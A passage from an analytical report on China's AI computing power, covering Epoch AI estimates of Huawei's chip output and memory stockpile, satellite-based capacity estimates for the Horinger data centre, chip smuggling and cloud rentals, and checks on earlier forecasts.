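| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei and lowest for Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80% by computing power. If that holds in 2026, all Chinese companies together will produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The American total is larger than Nvidia's, because companies such as Google design their own AI chips.

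The figures for Nvidia are estimates too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100 chips in the first quarter of 2022, with a range of 113,000 to 191,000.

The stockpile is the most delicate part of the Huawei calculation. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese firms had 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, each holding 16 gigabytes, and that 80% went to Huawei. That would have given Huawei about 166 million gigabytes. The chips it made in late 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 122 million, including waste, leaving about 45 million for 2026. With the same allowance for waste, that is enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because Huawei could have used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved part of its stockpile for 2026.

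If the stockpile was ten million stacks instead, Huawei would have started with 128 million gigabytes and, after the same use, had only six million left, enough for 40,000 chips. A stockpile 23% smaller would thus leave 86% less for 2026, because the estimate of what remains is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how far Huawei's total would fall.

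| Changed assumption | Fall in Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|
| Huawei makes half as many 950PRs | 22% |
| The stockpile was 10 million stacks, not 13 million | 21% |
| Huawei got no smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 18% |
| Chinese factories supply half as much HBM | 7% |

Foreign memory causes most of the uncertainty about 2026. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power is about 25-fold if analysts count all of Huawei's chips, but nearly 200-fold if they count only those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

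Chinese HBM will matter more once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen this year. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from another press report of Huawei's plans. Output can fall far short of such plans, as it did with the Soviet Union's well-known plans for personal computers.

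Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based partly on existing orders. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's counts gives an average price per chip of about $9,400 in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. The drop is plausible because half of the 2026 chips have cheaper memory, but fewer chips at higher prices would fit the same revenue.

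### The data centre at Horinger

Analysts can also base their estimates on the data centres where companies use the chips. Cottier and Bye, working for Epoch AI, estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, largely from satellite images.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing. They left out the northern part of the campus, where the buildings look almost the same but have far fewer cooling towers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as the industry average for the same space, so those buildings probably don't hold many.

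They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant the blades were moving. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be in use.

A building in operation may still have empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which gives the figures for each building, assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. At that rate, the three buildings would use 170 megawatts.

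Finally, Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside by assuming that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The ends of the range for Horinger would make this 3% or 12%.

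The chips can't be seen, so the assumption that the buildings with the most visible cooling hold AI chips is unconfirmed. Huawei's documents support it, since they indicate that the campus has servers meant mainly for training and running large models, but the buildings could still hold a different mix of chips.

Comparing electricity use would have made China look stronger. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will eventually use 1,531 megawatts and have 1.8 million H100 equivalents. Horinger now uses 11% as much power but has only 4% as much computing power, because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work.

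The comparison also depends on its date, because the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest in that month had 80,000 H100 equivalents, about as many as Horinger had two years later. Judged by Horinger's size, China was therefore two years behind, compared with four years in chips. Huawei could partly make up for its weaker chips by installing more of them.

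Comparing single sites leaves out most of a country's computing power. By August 2026 Horinger had used only about 11% of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, is larger than Horinger, with 123,000 H100 equivalents. That is about 11% of Colossus 2's computing power. The size of the largest site matters most for training a single very large model, while companies can run finished models at many smaller sites.

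### Imported, smuggled and rented computing power

Chinese companies have far more computing power than Chinese chips provide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That gives the United States about seven times as much as China. The gap is much smaller than Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in current output because China has also acquired many Nvidia chips.

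Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about two million.

Customs records give some evidence of this trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. But customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. If neither country records a smuggled chip correctly, an analyst may count it as still in Malaysia.

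Legal imports could change China's total faster than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that US exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so those chips alone would have exceeded China's estimated total at the end of 2025. But during 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, so permission to export chips is poor evidence of actual sales.

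The largest uncertainty is how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that Tencent had paid for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese company. Those 15,000 chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, almost half of Horinger's capacity, and would not appear in satellite images of China. Such rentals were legal at the time.

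*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and nine million H100 equivalents. The upper limit is high because the main American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, and nobody outside those companies knows how many of these Chinese customers use. Including the roughly two million in China, the total is between 2.7 million and 11 million. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower limit, since Chinese companies would have to rent nearly half of the world's supply to reach the upper one.

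Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The applications may give American officials better figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to know how China uses this computing power, the government needs something like a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. The rule's effect on the total will depend on existing contracts, because Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

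### How earlier estimates have held up

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China about 15%, and expected these shares to stay about the same. Epoch AI's later figures are 72% and about 10%. The estimate for the United States was close to Epoch AI's, but the estimate for China was about 50% higher. Some of the difference may come from smuggled chips that customs data missed.

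An early estimate of smuggling was probably too low. City Journal reports that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that 10%, and possibly as much as 40%, of China's AI training capacity in 2024 was smuggled. Epoch AI's later median estimate of about a third is near the top of that range, though it covers all chips acquired up to the end of 2025. Grunewald and Fist also expected smuggling to become China's main source of AI computing power. Under Epoch AI's median estimate, this had not happened by the end of 2025, but under its upper limit of 1.6 million H100 equivalents, it had.

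The Council on Foreign Relations underestimated Huawei if Epoch AI's figures are right. The Council argued that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 610,000 Ascend 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 460,000 H100s. A hundred times that would be 46 million, twice Nvidia's output for 2026 and probably more than half of its output for 2027. The Council's claim might still hold for chips made entirely from Chinese parts.

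Huawei's goal for the 950DT also seems to have been too low. According to a report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, the goal was about 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimates 320,000 for 2026. This comparison is provisional because Epoch AI made its estimate before the 950DT was in wide use.

All these checks compare one estimate with another, because nobody has published a full count of Chinese AI chips. Three of the four take their later figure from Epoch AI, and the fourth uses Epoch AI's customs analysis, so an error in Epoch AI's methods could affect every score.

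### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American AI companies lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly warns of a gap of up to nine months. China's lag in chips is much longer than these estimates.

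No company uses all of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch's figures imply for all of China at the end of 2025. It also estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. A Chinese company can therefore train a competitive model if it gets a large enough share of China's much smaller total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a single training run less than they affect an entire industry.

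More computing power also brings diminishing returns in research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much total computing power as China, but that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival. Parrack thinks this might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. A follower can also narrow the gap between models without better chips by training its model on the answers of a better one, a method known as distillation. The chip gap would show more in how many people each country's companies could serve and how many experiments they could run at once.

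### Whether the totals are too low or too high

Secrecy could make the Chinese totals too low. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own chip factories and that export controls do not cover all of them. Hidden factories or stockpiles would affect an estimate based on chip production, but hidden data centres would not.

Estimates may also fail to keep up with rapid growth. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. These chips would have as much computing power as all of Horinger had in August, and would make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The timing depends on how fast Huawei can make them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, which suggests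 that it can sell all it makes at home.

H100 equivalents can understate what Chinese chips can do because they measure only calculating speed, and memory bandwidth often matters more for running a model. Huawei's full 2026 output would equal about 1.15 million H100s in memory bandwidth, or about 5% of Nvidia's output, compared with just under 4% in calculating speed.

The totals may be too high, partly because they use the chips' advertised speeds. If every 950PR ran at the lower speed reported for Huawei's Atlas 350 card, Huawei's output for 2026 would fall by about 10%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's better software to let its customers use more of their chips' theoretical speed. Part of the Chinese total also depends on memory that Huawei may not have, or on HBM production lines whose yields are still uncertain.

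Reliability is harder to quantify. A training run can use thousands of chips for weeks, so frequent failures would waste much of their computing power. DeepSeek currently plans to use its new chips only to run models, not to train them. But according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, at least one Chinese company has made a large group of domestic chips work together reliably enough for training. To estimate how many Nvidia chips would match the group's output, an analyst would also need to know how long the training took and how often it had to restart.
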